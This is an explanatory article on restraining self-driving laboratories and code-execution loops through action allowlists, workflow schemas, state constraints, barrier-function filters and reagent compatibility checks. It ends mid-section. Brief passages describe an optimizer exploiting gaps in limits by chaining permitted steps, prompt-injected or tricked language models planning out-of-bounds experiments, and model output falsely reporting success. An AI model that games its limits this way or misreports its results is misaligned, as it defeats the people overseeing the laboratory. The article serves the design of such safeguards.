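# Restricted action vocabularies and containment tiers for automatically executed experiments

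## What an automatically executed experiment is, and why its actions are limited

An automatically executed experiment is one that software chooses and a machine carries out, often with nobody watching the individual steps. Two kinds of system run such experiments. In a self-driving laboratory, robots and instruments carry out the experiments, and the software uses the results to choose the next one. In a code-execution loop, the experiment is a program that the system writes and runs, and it uses the result to write the next program. The people responsible for such a system can restrict its actions by listing the permitted instructions and chemicals, capping the quantities, requiring a simulated run before a real one, and reserving certain approvals for a named person. These restrictions also block some experiments that would have been worth doing.

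The idea of a self-driving laboratory predates the term. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to Adam, a robot that studied the functions of yeast genes in the 2000s, and its successor Eve, which screened compounds for early drug discovery. By King's definition, an automated laboratory is self-driving only if the machine both selects and interprets the experiments in a closed loop, so a pipetting robot that follows a chemist's script all night does not qualify.

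### One turn of the cycle

Adam's work shows what the machine has to do between one experiment and the next. The third step below gets little attention in most descriptions, but it matters a good deal for limiting the machine's actions.

1. *Represent what is known.* Adam stored its background biology and its competing hypotheses as statements in logic, with a probability for each hypothesis.
2. *Select.* The selector, the part of the system that picks the next experiment from the candidates, looks for one whose result would tell the hypotheses apart.
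3. *Translate.* Software turns "grow this strain with that nutrient" into a protocol: which plate, which well, how many microlitres, what temperature, how long.
4. *Execute.* Robots carry out the protocol.
5. *Analyse.* Software turns raw instrument readings into a result.
6. *Update.* The system revises the probabilities, and the next turn begins from there.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new inorganic materials, runs experiments past midnight with the building empty. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes robots that move powders through ovens and x-ray scanners, with each result informing the next experiment. When a rack jams or a sample spills, everything stops, and a graduate student gets an e-mail and can try to fix the problem remotely.

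A code-execution loop is simpler. King describes systems that break a goal into subtasks, write and run software, inspect the output, find the errors and change the plan. For example, a system trying to find out why a sales forecast goes wrong at weekends might use earlier outputs to write a script that refits the forecast without public holidays. It runs the script and, if the error barely changes, drops the holiday explanation and writes a script to test the next one. No translation step is needed because the program is already the protocol, and a full cycle may take seconds. The experiment can affect anything the program can reach, including files, other machines and perhaps a budget.

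One way people have always limited these systems is by defining the options they can choose from. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, distinguish the search space (the variables and values allowed) from experiment selection (the runs chosen within it). In the middle grades of software autonomy they report, people define the search space and the computer selects the experiments. The computer does both only at the top grade. The first published self-driving laboratory for optimizing chemical reactions, which dates from 1988, needed no written safety policy because it raised yields by adjusting only two variables, the amount of one reagent or the reaction time.

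Recent systems can run thousands of experiments. In a run that Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI reported in early 2026, the language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making protein without living cells, and Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston tested them. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40% reduction in cost per gram against the previous best. According to Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, people chose the objective and the experimental guardrails in advance, GPT-5 worked out the details, and the laboratory executed them. The biggest improvement came at a stage where people had also supplied better DNA and a better cell extract, so the gains were not all due to the model. The run covered more than 36,000 reactions in six rounds over six months. To approve every reaction, a person would have had to approve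 about 200 a day, including weekends. Approving each round is feasible, but each approval then covers thousands of reactions that the person has not checked individually.

### Equal information, unequal side effects

How does a selector decide that one experiment is better than another? A common score is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the hypotheses that an experiment is predicted to bring. Entropy is the usual measure of uncertainty. For hypotheses with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has an entropy of zero. Write T for the hypotheses, D for the data so far, e for the experiment and y for its possible outcomes. Then

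EIG(e) = H(T | D) − Σ p(y | e, D) · H(T | D, e, y)

where the sum runs over the outcomes y. In words, it is the entropy before the experiment minus the entropy that will remain afterwards on average, with each outcome weighted by its predicted probability.

Suppose an unlabelled one-litre bottle is equally likely to hold plain water or salt water. One test is to put a drop on a conductivity probe, and another is to boil the whole bottle dry and look for a crust of salt. If neither test ever errs, each removes all the uncertainty, so each has an expected information gain of exactly one bit. The formula for expected information gain does not include side effects, meaning any changes a test makes in the world beyond the information it yields. The first test wets the probe, while the second uses up the whole litre, occupies a hotplate for a long while and leaves a hot, dry vessel in a room that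 may be empty.

The problem gets worse if the probe gives the wrong answer one time in ten. After a reading, the odds are 90 to 10, so the remaining entropy is about 0.47 bits and the expected gain falls to about 0.53 bits. A selector that ranks experiments by information alone will now boil the bottle, even though a person would probably use the probe again.

A program can count the duplicate rows in a copy of a customer table, or it can get the same number by deleting the duplicates from the original and counting how many rows disappeared.

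One repair is to subtract a penalty from the score for each side effect, which works only for side effects that somebody has thought of and assigned a penalty. The other is to remove boiling from the available actions. If the campaign (a series of experiments run towards one objective under one set of limits) has no instruction that switches on a hotplate, the selector cannot choose boiling, however well it scores. To write an allowlist, which permits only the actions on it, the designer has to know what the campaign needs. This is much easier than writing a denylist, which permits whatever it does not forbid, because the designer would then have to foresee everything that could go wrong.

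### Why a model that only predicts still acts

A system that only predicts and has no goals may still be unsafe when it chooses experiments. The best-developed proposal for such a system is the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It is non-agentic, which means that they design it to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, not to pursue goals in the world. They think it could still do science. It maintains a probability distribution over the theories that might explain the data and uses that distribution to sample experiments, with a higher chance for the more informative ones. Sampling, rather than always taking the top scorer, affects how hard the system pushes against its limits. People then "perform or simulate" the experiments and add the new observations to the data.

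Nobody can list all possible experiments, so Bengio and colleagues would train one neural network to generate them and another to estimate their information gain. To make synthetic training data for the estimator, the system draws a candidate experiment, then a theory that bears on it, then an outcome that would follow if the theory were true, and computes from these how informative the experiment is. This happens inside a computer and affects nothing outside it. But the score is the same one as in the bottle example, and it doesn't account for an experiment's side effects. Bengio and colleagues therefore put a guardrail around the experiment generator to keep out dangerous or unethical experiments.

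The guardrail is a second use of the same kind of model. It estimates the probability that a proposed experiment violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and rejects the experiment if the estimate is above a threshold. The guardrail is therefore a gate, meaning a check that an experiment must pass before execution. Any gate can reject acceptable experiments (false rejections) or approve experiments it should have rejected (false acceptances). Lowering the guardrail's threshold makes false rejections more likely, while raising it makes false acceptances more likely.

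Bengio and colleagues concede that even a Scientist AI that only answers questions affects the world, because its users act on the answers. In their cycle, a person handles the step between sampling an experiment and running it. A self-driving laboratory replaces that person with a robot. The model has the same parameters and training objective as before and still only predicts, but its output now turns on the hotplate. Whether the combination should be called an "agent" is partly a matter of definition. For the person responsible for the laboratory, the important fact is that no human decision remains between the model's output and the machine's motion, so any restraint has to be placed there.

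Bengio and colleagues come close to this conclusion. They write that when an AI designs real experiments to reduce uncertainty, its designers must guard against plans that tamper with the sources of the information. They suggest excluding such tampering from the experiment's scope, which is a limit on actions. Unlike the guardrail, which is only as good as its estimate of harm, a limit on actions can work without an estimate. For example, a pump that cannot deliver more than five millilitres per run stays within that limit even when the model is badly wrong about what is dangerous.

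### Error, optimization and misuse

Limits may have to withstand three different things, and a limit that copes well with one of them can be useless against another.

Automatically executed experiments usually go wrong through honest error. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint, lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination, mixed-up samples and protocols whose intent is ambiguous among the problems in automated biology. In chemistry, *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) warns of accidents that range from near-misses to catastrophic failures. Limiting actions cannot prevent every error, because an experiment can be carried out safely and still lead to a wrong claim. The A-Lab's best-known paper, from 2023, claimed dozens of new materials, and its authors had to correct it after outside researchers questioned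 whether the materials were really new.

Pressure from an optimizer is less familiar. Bengio and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. They argue that heavy computation can amplify a small ambiguity in a safety instruction, much as people with enough at stake find ways to obey the letter of a law and defeat its purpose. If a flaw in the limits lets through one bad experiment in a million, blind mistakes will rarely hit it. But if the experiments it lets through also score higher, a search will move toward them without any malice. For example, if the limits cap heating at ten minutes per instruction, a search over protocols may well produce twelve heating instructions in a row. King points out that the physical world does not set out to deceive the scientist. This helps a machine that interprets results, but it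 doesn't help a gate, because the gate's input comes from the selector.

Deliberate misuse can occur without any malfunction. A person with access can request a harmful experiment with a valid protocol and quantities within bounds, and the robots can carry it out without error. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that automated laboratories reduce the practical expertise a user needs, which makes both useful research and dangerous work easier. Checking whether an experiment will run correctly does not detect this kind of misuse, so a person or system has to assess what the experiment is for and who is requesting it.

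The table below roughly matches the main kinds of limit to these threats. The last column is a judgement about which threat each limit mainly addresses, and several limits also help against others.

| Limit | What it does | Chiefly aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Action vocabulary | It fixes the complete set of instructions, with their allowed parameters, that the system can have executed. | Error, optimizer pressure |
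| Reagent allowlist | It names the materials that a campaign may use and shuts out all others. | Error, misuse |
| Bounds on quantities | They cap volumes, temperatures, durations and running totals. | Error; optimizer pressure if they cover totals |
| Limits on a program's reach | They close off the files, networks and spending that an experiment in code does not need. | Error, optimizer pressure |
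| Simulation-first gating | It runs the proposed experiment in a software model and checks the result before the real run. | Error |
| Containment tiers | They sort experiments into grades that fix the equipment, practices and approvals, as biosafety levels do for work with microbes. | Error, and the damage from any failure |
| Sign-off points | They stop the process until a named person approves. | Misuse, and whatever the other limits leave unsettled |

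### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turns a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment. Its makers described it in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. According to IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置*, earlier automated laboratories usually relied on experts to configure the instruments, prescribe the procedure and set the rules of optimization, and used AI for particular stages. In AutoDNA, several AI agents share nearly all of the work. They search the literature, choose reagents, design the protocol, write the code for the instruments, analyse the results and revise the plan.

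To make this possible, the team described each instrument's abilities as a set of "atomic services", with a plain-language description and a uniform way to call them from code. They did this for convenience, so that the model would not need to handle the differences between machines. But if the agents can reach the instruments only through these services, the list of services is also an action vocabulary, and whoever edits it decides what the agents can do.

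中村 (2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that AutoDNA coordinates more than 20 kinds of equipment. In its longest demonstration, it encoded digital data, synthesized DNA to carry the data, stored the DNA, sequenced it and decoded the result. The team reports that this took 11,382 instrument operations and recovered the data without error.

People still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents and restocked supplies. Turner adds that they also got the system working again after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only nucleic acids, not cells or animals. The paper did not test whether a novice could use such a system for dangerous work, so it offers little evidence for either alarm or reassurance on that point.

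The published doubts, which Turner relays from *Nature*'s news report and commentary, concern oversight. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected that "you set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop". Haibo Chen, who co-wrote the paper, conceded most of the objection, answering that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps for human authorization and the ability to monitor and pause experiments in progress. But with over eleven thousand operations in a single chain, being "in the loop" cannot mean approving each one, and Chen's answer does not specify where the authorization steps should go.

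AutoDNA guards against errors by checking the instrument code in simulation before execution. Turner says this might catch an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the machine. But James Zou, who wrote the commentary in *Nature*, says, "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." He wants laboratories to screen the proposed experiments themselves before anything runs. Turner would add access controls and records of who authorized what. He would also test the complete system, with agents that can take actions as well as write text, to find out whether the screening catches prohibited experiments in time.

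## Writing the list of permitted instructions and their bounds

AutoDNA lists its instrument services for convenience. Anyone writing such a list to limit what a system can do first has to decide how much a single entry covers. An entry can be a whole method that a chemist has already approved, a single operation such as "heat" or "transfer", or a statement in a general programming language. This choice determines which experiments the system can propose and how much anyone can check before the robot moves.

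### How much work one instruction does

Approved methods give the tightest control. The laboratory's staff write and test a method, such as "measure the acidity of the sample in well N", and leave only N blank. They can run it at its extremes before the campaign starts, so they have a good idea of everything it will do. However, the system can't run an experiment nobody prepared. Some builders of data-analysis systems accept this limit. *ChatSpatial*, a system for analysing gene activity across tissue, has a language model choose among tools whose input forms have already been validated. Its builders prefer this to letting the model write code, which leads to invented functions and wrong parameters.

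A general programming language can express any experiment the instruments can perform, including ones with loops and conditions, such as "add acid, one millilitre at a time, until the pH falls to 4". This instruction is harmless if the pH probe works, but if the probe is dead and always reads 7, the program empties the acid bottle. Reading the program beforehand can't show which will happen, because the outcome depends on the probe. Rice's theorem, from 1953, also rules out any procedure that could decide for every program whether it will ever do some particular thing, such as open a valve. A checker can still reject every program it cannot analyse, but this excludes many good ones. Alternatively, it can monitor the commands as the program issues them, but it may then find a problem only halfway through an experiment.

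Typed unit operations lie between approved methods and general code. The model assembles small steps into a protocol, which can be one that nobody wrote in advance. Each parameter has a declared kind and unit, so "80" in a temperature field can only mean 80 °C. Software can check every step against its range, and it can then check the whole sequence because a plain list of steps has a known length and no hidden branches.

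It is sensible to use the coarsest entries that still cover the campaign. A lot of industrial work needs less freedom than one might think. A materials company told Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (*Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*, 2026) that roughly three-quarters of its formulation work recombines known components with small variations. Approved methods with a few blanks to fill in would probably cover most of that work. The rest needs unit operations, which a laboratory can put on the same list.

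### XDL, a vocabulary of unit operations

Laboratory robots are the strongest means of executing physical actions but the least portable, according to *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research systems. Leroy Cronin's group in Glasgow developed XDL, a programming language for chemistry, to solve the portability problem. *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution of the chemical synthesis* (Mehr, Craven and colleagues, 2020) describes 44 top-level steps, including "add", "separate" and "evaporate", each with a name and a set of properties. A protocol refers to abstract vessels, such as "reactor", without specifying which flask on which bench to use.

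In their running example, a typical sentence from a written synthesis describes stirring in 125 mL of acetic acid and then keeping the mixture at 87 °C for 15 hours. Software turns this into an "add" step, with 125 mL and stirring as properties, and a "heat" step at 87 °C. Mehr and colleagues warn against blindly trusting an automatic translation from prose, so a chemist then reviews the steps in an editor that shows each one as an English sentence with editable blanks. The chemist can specify, for instance, whether the stirrer stays on during the heating.

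A second file describes the actual equipment as a graph showing which pump connects to which valve and which valve to which flask. The compiler matches the abstract reactor to a real one and confirms that 87 °C is within the platform's temperature range. It then expands each step into smaller ones until only basic hardware commands remain. The group made 12 compounds from the literature this way, including the painkiller lidocaine.

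XDL's makers did not design it for containment. The temperature check confirms that the heater can reach 87 °C, but not that this mixture should be that hot. XDL's structure still suits limits well, because the person responsible can delete the steps that a campaign doesn't need and narrow the platform's range. In *Chemputation and the Standardization of Chemical Informatics*, Hammer, Leonov and colleagues argue for a standard language and a shared set of terms for chemical operations, mainly to make results reproducible. A standard would also let two laboratories compare their limits, since "heat" would have the same parameters in both.

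Suppose a campaign studies how temperature, salt and time affect the amount of dye that chopped leaves release into water. Its whole vocabulary might fit in a small table.

| Instruction | Bounds on one use | Bounds across the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Water or salt solution, 0.5–10 mL | The vessel never holds more than 60 mL |
| Heat | 25–80 °C, 1–30 minutes | At most 120 minutes in total, with the stirrer on and at least 20 mL in the vessel |
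| Stir | 100–500 turns per minute | None |
| Transfer | 0.5–10 mL, from the vessel to a sample vial | No vial holds more than 10 mL |
| Measure | Colour of one vial | None |

People tend to write the limits in the middle column first and may stop there. But ten additions of 10 mL each satisfy those limits and still put 100 mL into a vessel with a limit of 60 mL. The cap on total heating time also keeps individually permitted steps from adding up to too much.

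The list also needs an entry for communication faults. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which every instrument call includes a role (the capability it needs), an operation, its parameters, rules for timeouts and retries, and a key that identifies duplicates. The key guards against a common accident. A pump adds 10 mL, the network loses its reply, and the software sends the command again. Without the key, the vessel would receive 20 mL, even though both commands were within bounds. Before sending anything to a device, the software also checks units, ranges, preconditions and whether another process has locked the equipment.

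### How each kind of list fails

Suppose someone connects an ultrasonic bath to the leaf-dye laboratory, and the control software gains a "sonicate" instruction. Under an allowlist, the system cannot use the new instruction. If ultrasound would have been a good way to get dye out of leaves, this is a false rejection, but the researcher who wanted to use it finds out the same day and asks for the instruction to be allowed.

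Under a denylist that forbids heating above 80 °C, the system can use the sonication bath at once. Long sonication also warms the liquid, but whoever wrote the list was thinking about the hotplate. Nobody gets an error message, so nobody has a reason to recheck the list until something overheats or an auditor reviews it. The best argument for allowlists is that ordinary use exposes their mistakes, whereas a denylist's mistakes can go unnoticed for years.

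A denylist still makes sense where nobody could list everything acceptable. ChemCrow, a chemistry assistant built on a language model, takes requests about a vast range of molecules. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, describes how ChemCrow screens these requests against lists of controlled chemicals. Acceptable materials are easier to list for a robot, because a laboratory stocks a limited number of them. *Safe-SDL* calls for allowlists of materials at the robot as a second line of defence, in case someone tricks the language model into planning something harmful.

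An allowlist must also cover the repairs that a language model often proposes when a step fails, which a hurried designer may send straight to the machine. *CyberNeuro* (2026), a system for analysing brain scans, returns every revised action to the validator that checked the original, so a repair cannot introduce an unregistered command. The validator is ordinary deterministic code. After the run, further checks confirm that the expected files exist and that software can read them, because model output reporting success is not evidence that the job succeeded.

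The list will need additions, and a record of rejected proposals is the obvious place to find candidates. Zhang and colleagues would log rejected proposals separately from device faults, which makes such a record easy to read. If the system has proposed ultrasound forty times, a reviewer should consider adding it. The reviewer has to judge each new instruction together with everything already on the list. For example, the otherwise harmless instruction "seal the vessel" can burst glassware if the list also includes "heat."

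### Requests that must fit a form

Researchers would rather describe an experiment in ordinary language than fill in fields, and language models let them do so. This becomes a problem when the same model also decides what runs. Strickland and colleagues propose separating the two roles. The model keeps what they call conversational authority, so it can discuss, suggest and ask questions. Execution authority belongs to a schema, a machine-readable form that fixes the fields, their types and their permitted values. A workflow runs only if all of it, including the dependencies between steps, fits the schema.

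In the leaf-dye laboratory, a researcher might type "warm it up a bit and see if more colour comes out". The form has a temperature field, and the message gives no temperature, so the model has to ask. The researcher answers "60 °C for twenty minutes", the model fills in the form, and software validates it. If the model entered 95 °C, which is out of bounds, the software would reject the form even if the conversation contained good reasons for that temperature. It would also reject an out-of-bounds request that came from a hostile instruction hidden in a document the model had read.

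Validating the complete workflow is the more demanding part of the proposal. Many existing systems validate each tool call separately, as in the middle column of the table, which allows all ten of the 10 mL additions. A schema for the whole workflow can add up the volumes before the first pump starts.

Strickland and colleagues base the design on interviews with 18 experts from ten industrial organizations, all reached through the network of Intellegens, the company where most of the research team works. The experts wanted free conversation and strict, repeatable execution. Safety was a fairly small part of the reason. Nine of the ten organizations raised safety and ethical boundaries, but the theme came up only 25 times, compared with 191 for connecting the system to existing software. The interviews therefore show demand mainly for reproducibility, and a laboratory that adopts a schema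 for that reason still has to choose bounds with safety in mind.

Strickland and colleagues also scored 20 existing systems from 1 to 5 on strictness of execution and on freedom of conversation, and no system did well on both. This is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it looks, because language models did the scoring. Their close agreement across 15 sessions and three model families shows that they applied the scale consistently, but not that their scores were right. Strickland and colleagues also concede that the trade-off is partly a matter of definition, because a system that lets conversation drive execution directly will tend to lack a check between the two. They present their own architecture as a proposal and call an empirical test of it the most pressing next step.

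*From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a population genetics system that gives the language model less to do. The model extracts an intent, which is a short record of the populations, chromosomes and gene regions the researcher asked about, and ordinary code, not the model, builds the workflow from it. Identical intents always produce identical workflows. In the leaf-dye laboratory, the model would write something like "temperatures 40, 60 and 80; three repeats", and a program that people had already tested would produce every "add", "heat" and "stir".

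With a schema gate, the model may arrange the steps as it likes, so safety depends on the checks catching every bad arrangement. With a generator, a bad arrangement can appear only if the generator has a bug. This makes the generator easier to trust but much less flexible. Balis and colleagues note that each new field of research needs its own generator, and they tested only one.

They also measured how often the model gets the intent right. On 150 test queries, the best of three models matched every field in 44% of cases without help, and in 83% when given documents in which experts had written down the vocabulary, for example that "British" corresponds to the population code GBR. All three models scored 100% on queries that used exact codes or common synonyms, and most of the remaining errors came from vague, indirect or invalid requests. If the model picks a real population code but the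 wrong one, the generator will build a valid workflow for the wrong population. Their system shows the plan to the researcher before it runs, and that review is the main protection against such errors.

In other systems, too, a request can be valid but wrong. *El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026) describes a computational chemistry system that validates the inputs of each step and restricts which steps may follow it. In one of the paper's harder exercises, GPT-4.1 frequently supplied cycloalkenes where the task called for cycloalkanes. Both are legitimate molecules, so a type check would not catch the error.

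Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, planted faults in two scientific workflows and counted how many invalid results were released. Their language model could choose only from a fixed menu of corrective actions, and the software treated any malformed or unlisted choice as a decision to do nothing. In 60 test cases, fixed rules without result validation released 37 invalid results, while validating every candidate result released none. The faults were synthetic, and the tests concern results rather than requests. Even so, a laboratory that checks only the form of its requests should expect some invalid results.

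### Ten trillion protocols from twenty instructions

A safety officer could review a list of 20 instructions in an afternoon, but could not review every protocol the list permits. With 20 choices at each of 10 steps, there are 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10.24 trillion. Reviewing one per second would take about 325,000 years. If each instruction also has ten possible parameter settings, the count rises to about 10²³.

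Rules about order greatly reduce the number of possible sequences. If only four instructions may follow any given one, as in a graph of the kind that Bai and colleagues use, the number of ten-step sequences falls to 20 × 4⁹, or about 5.2 million. A computer can check that many but a person can't, and a few more steps or settings would make the number too large for a computer as well.

Reviewers can check the 20 instructions individually instead of reviewing ten trillion sequences. They first describe the laboratory's condition at any moment by a list of numbers, called its state, and define which states are acceptable. They then show, for each instruction, that if the laboratory starts in an acceptable state, it stays in acceptable states until the instruction ends. If this holds for all 20 instructions, then by induction it also holds for any sequence of them, however long.

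The state has to include everything the limits depend on. The cap of 120 minutes of heating depends on the minutes already used, and safe sealing depends on whether the lid is on. If the designer leaves one of these out, the proof can be valid and still miss the hazard.

### Safe-SDL: limits on the state of the laboratory

*Safe-SDL* builds on this idea. It borrows a term from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which for a car means the conditions in which it may drive itself. For a laboratory the domain is a set of states. Write x for the state, which includes temperatures, pressures, the positions of robot arms, stocks of material and progress through the procedure. The domain consists of all the states for which

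c_i(x) ≤ 0, for i = 1, …, m

where each c_i expresses one requirement. With T for the temperature in °C, V for the volume in millilitres and M for the minutes of heating so far, three of the leaf-dye limits become T − 80 ≤ 0, V − 60 ≤ 0 and M − 120 ≤ 0. Other constraints can keep a robot arm out of a region, keep incompatible chemicals apart or require one step to come before another.

A request to change the state then goes through a fixed order of steps, which *Safe-SDL* models on database transactions and calls CRUTD.

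1. *Create.* The AI planner submits the change it wants, and the system logs the request with the reasoning behind it.
2. *Read.* The system locks the equipment involved, so that no other process can interfere, and records the current sensor readings.
3. *Undergo.* A digital twin, which is a software model kept in step with the real laboratory, simulates the change along its whole course as well as at its end.
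4. *Test.* Software checks the simulated course against the constraints.
5. *Do.* Only now do commands go to the hardware. Execution stops if the readings depart too far from the prediction.
6. *Confirm.* The system compares the state it reached with the state it intended and releases the lock.

If testing or execution fails, the system aborts and adds an entry to the log. *Safe-SDL* illustrates the order with a planner that proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The digital twin predicts a spike to 300 °C, the test fails, and the planner receives guidance to slow down. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the new plan passes.

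The order matters because the laboratory can change between the check and the action. Without the lock, a second process could add liquid to the vessel after the simulation had shown there was enough room. A half-finished experiment can't be completely undone like a database transaction, because nobody can take the catalyst back out of the flask. Once the "do" step has begun, an abort can at best bring the equipment to a safe condition, so most of the protection has to come from the earlier steps.

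### A filter that changes a command as little as possible

The transaction deals with commands one at a time, while temperatures move continuously. For the time during execution, *Safe-SDL* adds a control barrier function, a technique from control theory. It needs a number h(x) that measures the margin of safety: positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter lets the margin shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

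dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Near the edge h is small, so the system may approach it only slowly. At the edge h is zero, and the margin may not shrink at all. If the planner's command satisfies this condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. If not, the filter substitutes the permitted command closest to the one requested, by minimizing the squared difference between the two.

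Take the leaf-dye vessel, with its limit of 80 °C. Suppose it loses heat in proportion to how far it is above a room temperature of 25 °C, and let u be the heater's contribution in degrees per minute:

dT/dt = −0.1(T − 25) + u

The margin is h = 80 − T, so dh/dt = 0.1(T − 25) − u. With γ = 0.2 per minute, the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.1(T − 25) + 0.2(80 − T)

At 75 °C the right-hand side is 5 + 1 = 6. If the planner requests 10, the heater gets 6. Of that, 5 replaces the heat the vessel is losing, and the other 1 raises the temperature by one degree per minute. The full 10 would raise it by five degrees per minute, taking it past 80 °C in little more than a minute. The cap keeps falling as the vessel warms, reaching 5.5 at 80 °C, where it exactly balances the heat loss. If the model is right, the temperature approaches the limit without crossing it.

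With these numbers, the filter is conservative and starts to reduce a request for 10 at only 35 °C, so the vessel takes longer to heat. With γ = 1, the cap at 75 °C is 5 + 5 = 10, so the filter allows the same request unchanged. In theory the limit still holds, but the vessel is then five degrees below it and warming by five degrees per minute, which leaves little time to notice that something is wrong.

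Unlike a refusal, a filter can leave doubt about which experiment took place, because the laboratory runs a different experiment from the one the selector chose. If the recorded value is 10 but the heater delivered 6, the selector will learn something false about how heating affects the dye. The log should therefore include both the requested command and the executed one.

### What the guarantee assumes

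The mathematics guarantees that a system that starts in the safe region stays there, provided the equation describes the real vessel, the sensors continuously report its true state, and the controls can influence the dangerous quantity strongly enough. The leaf-dye vessel shows how much each condition matters if the planner keeps requesting 10.

If the thermometer reads three degrees low, the filter calculates correctly from the wrong temperature, and the vessel settles at 81.5 °C while the display shows 78.5 °C. An error in the equation can do more damage. If a reaction in the vessel adds two degrees per minute that the equation leaves out, the temperature settles at 90 °C, ten degrees over the limit, even though the filter is running normally. Mixing permitted liquids can release heat in this way. If a reaction adds more than 5.5 degrees per minute at 80 °C, even switching the heater off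 won't keep the temperature within the limit, because the vessel cannot lose heat that fast. The vessel can also overheat if the controller crashes. If that happens at 75 °C and the heater stays at 6, the temperature passes 80 °C after about seven minutes.

Engineers can address all of these problems with ordinary measures. They can set the software limit at 70 °C when the real danger begins at 80 °C, fit a second thermometer, and add a thermal cut-out that works without software. *Safe-SDL* recommends checking that independent sensors agree and using passive devices such as relief valves on pressure vessels. It also reports that incidents in autonomous laboratories have typically resulted from a gap in the definition of the operating domain, a missing sensor, or weak validation of a generated procedure. A barrier function alone would not fix any of these causes.

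*Safe-SDL* is largely a framework assembled from control theory and features of existing laboratory software. It presents the catalyst case as a documented intervention, but it describes itself as version 1.0 and leaves empirical results from deployments to future versions. Its main evidence from testing is that language models do badly on laboratory safety benchmarks, which is a good reason to want limits outside the model but little evidence of how well these particular limits work.

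Zhang and colleagues' system includes a runtime gate also called Safe-SDL. They have written an initial version of the control software but have not yet systematically validated hardware and safety. They have also specified, but not yet run, a benchmark to examine, among other questions, whether the gate contains faults and how much it slows the laboratory down.

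## Choosing permitted reagents and checking their combinations

The leaf-dye laboratory adds only water and salt solution, so its designer can set limits on volume and temperature without worrying about what might react. Most campaigns need more reagents. Suppose a laboratory stocks 40, and a chemist has judged each one acceptable. The robot can combine them in 780 pairs, 9,880 sets of three and 91,390 sets of four. At two minutes each, the chemist could review the pairs in 26 hours, but the sets of four would take about a year and a half of full-time work. With five possible amounts of each reagent, the sets of four give about 57 million recipes, or about 1.4 billion if the order of addition also varies.

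A mixture of acceptable reagents can still be unacceptable. Baking soda and citric acid can share a packet as dry powders, and each dissolves safely in water on its own. If both go into the same water, they react and give off carbon dioxide. The gas is harmless in an open cup, but enough of it can burst a sealed glass vessel.

Order and temperature matter too. Chemistry students learn to add concentrated acid to water, never the reverse, because mixing releases heat and a little water added to a lot of acid can boil and spray. The vessel may also hold residue from the previous experiment. Waste lines are especially easy to forget, and two experiments that are each safe can drain into the same bottle and form a mixture that was in neither proposal.

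A more careful list is part of the remedy. Each entry should specify a concentration as well as a name. Pharmacies sell 3% hydrogen peroxide as an antiseptic, but the 30% solution that laboratories buy is corrosive. The designer can also permit recipes instead of individual reagents. If the 40 reagents are 4 solvents, 30 samples and 6 additives, and every experiment uses one of each, the robot can make only 720 combinations instead of 9,880.

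*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt et al., 2026) describes a dye-making campaign with this kind of structure. The plate had 28 wells. Four were controls, and each of the other 24 combined the same starting material with one of six oxidant systems at one of four strengths. An AI agent proposed the screen, which was small enough for a few chemists to discuss in one meeting, and chemists reviewed it before people prepared the plate.

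### Reactivity groups and incompatibility tables

Larger campaigns need software to check combinations, usually by sorting chemicals into reactivity groups, such as acids or alcohols, whose members tend to react in similar ways. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration maintain a public classification. *BioScript* (Ott, Loveless and colleagues, 2018) reports that this classification sorted 9,800 chemicals into 68 groups and rated combinations as Incompatible, Caution or Compatible. Grouping reduces the number of pairs to check from about 48 million pairs of chemicals to 2,278 pairs of different groups.

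The software also has to track which groups are in each vessel as reagents are added. After the robot mixes an acid with an alcohol, the vessel contains both groups, plus the groups of anything the two may have produced. The software checks the next reagent against all of them. It doesn't have to enumerate the 91,390 sets of four, because it looks up only the pairs that arise in the protocol it is checking.

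Pairwise tables handle the baking soda example poorly. If the table rates baking soda and citric acid as compatible because the dry powders don't react, the software won't flag the fizzing that occurs in water. If the table rates them as incompatible, the software will reject a dry mixture that shops sell in packets. The table also gives each pair a single rating, regardless of quantity, temperature or order of addition.

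Some hazards are missing from tables because nobody has recorded them yet. The Chemical Safety Library, an open collection of hazardous reactions, relies on chemists to submit incidents. Durbin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Chemical Safety Library*, set out to add more hazardous reactions of two or more reagents to it. A pair missing from such a collection may be safe, or its hazard may not have been reported. A gate should therefore refuse a pair that has no entry, as an allowlist would.

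### BioScript

Ott and colleagues' language, BioScript, is the clearest worked example of a compatibility check that runs before the experiment. It controls a small chip that uses electrodes to move droplets around a grid. Its programs read like recipes, with instructions such as "mix", "heat", "split" and "detect".

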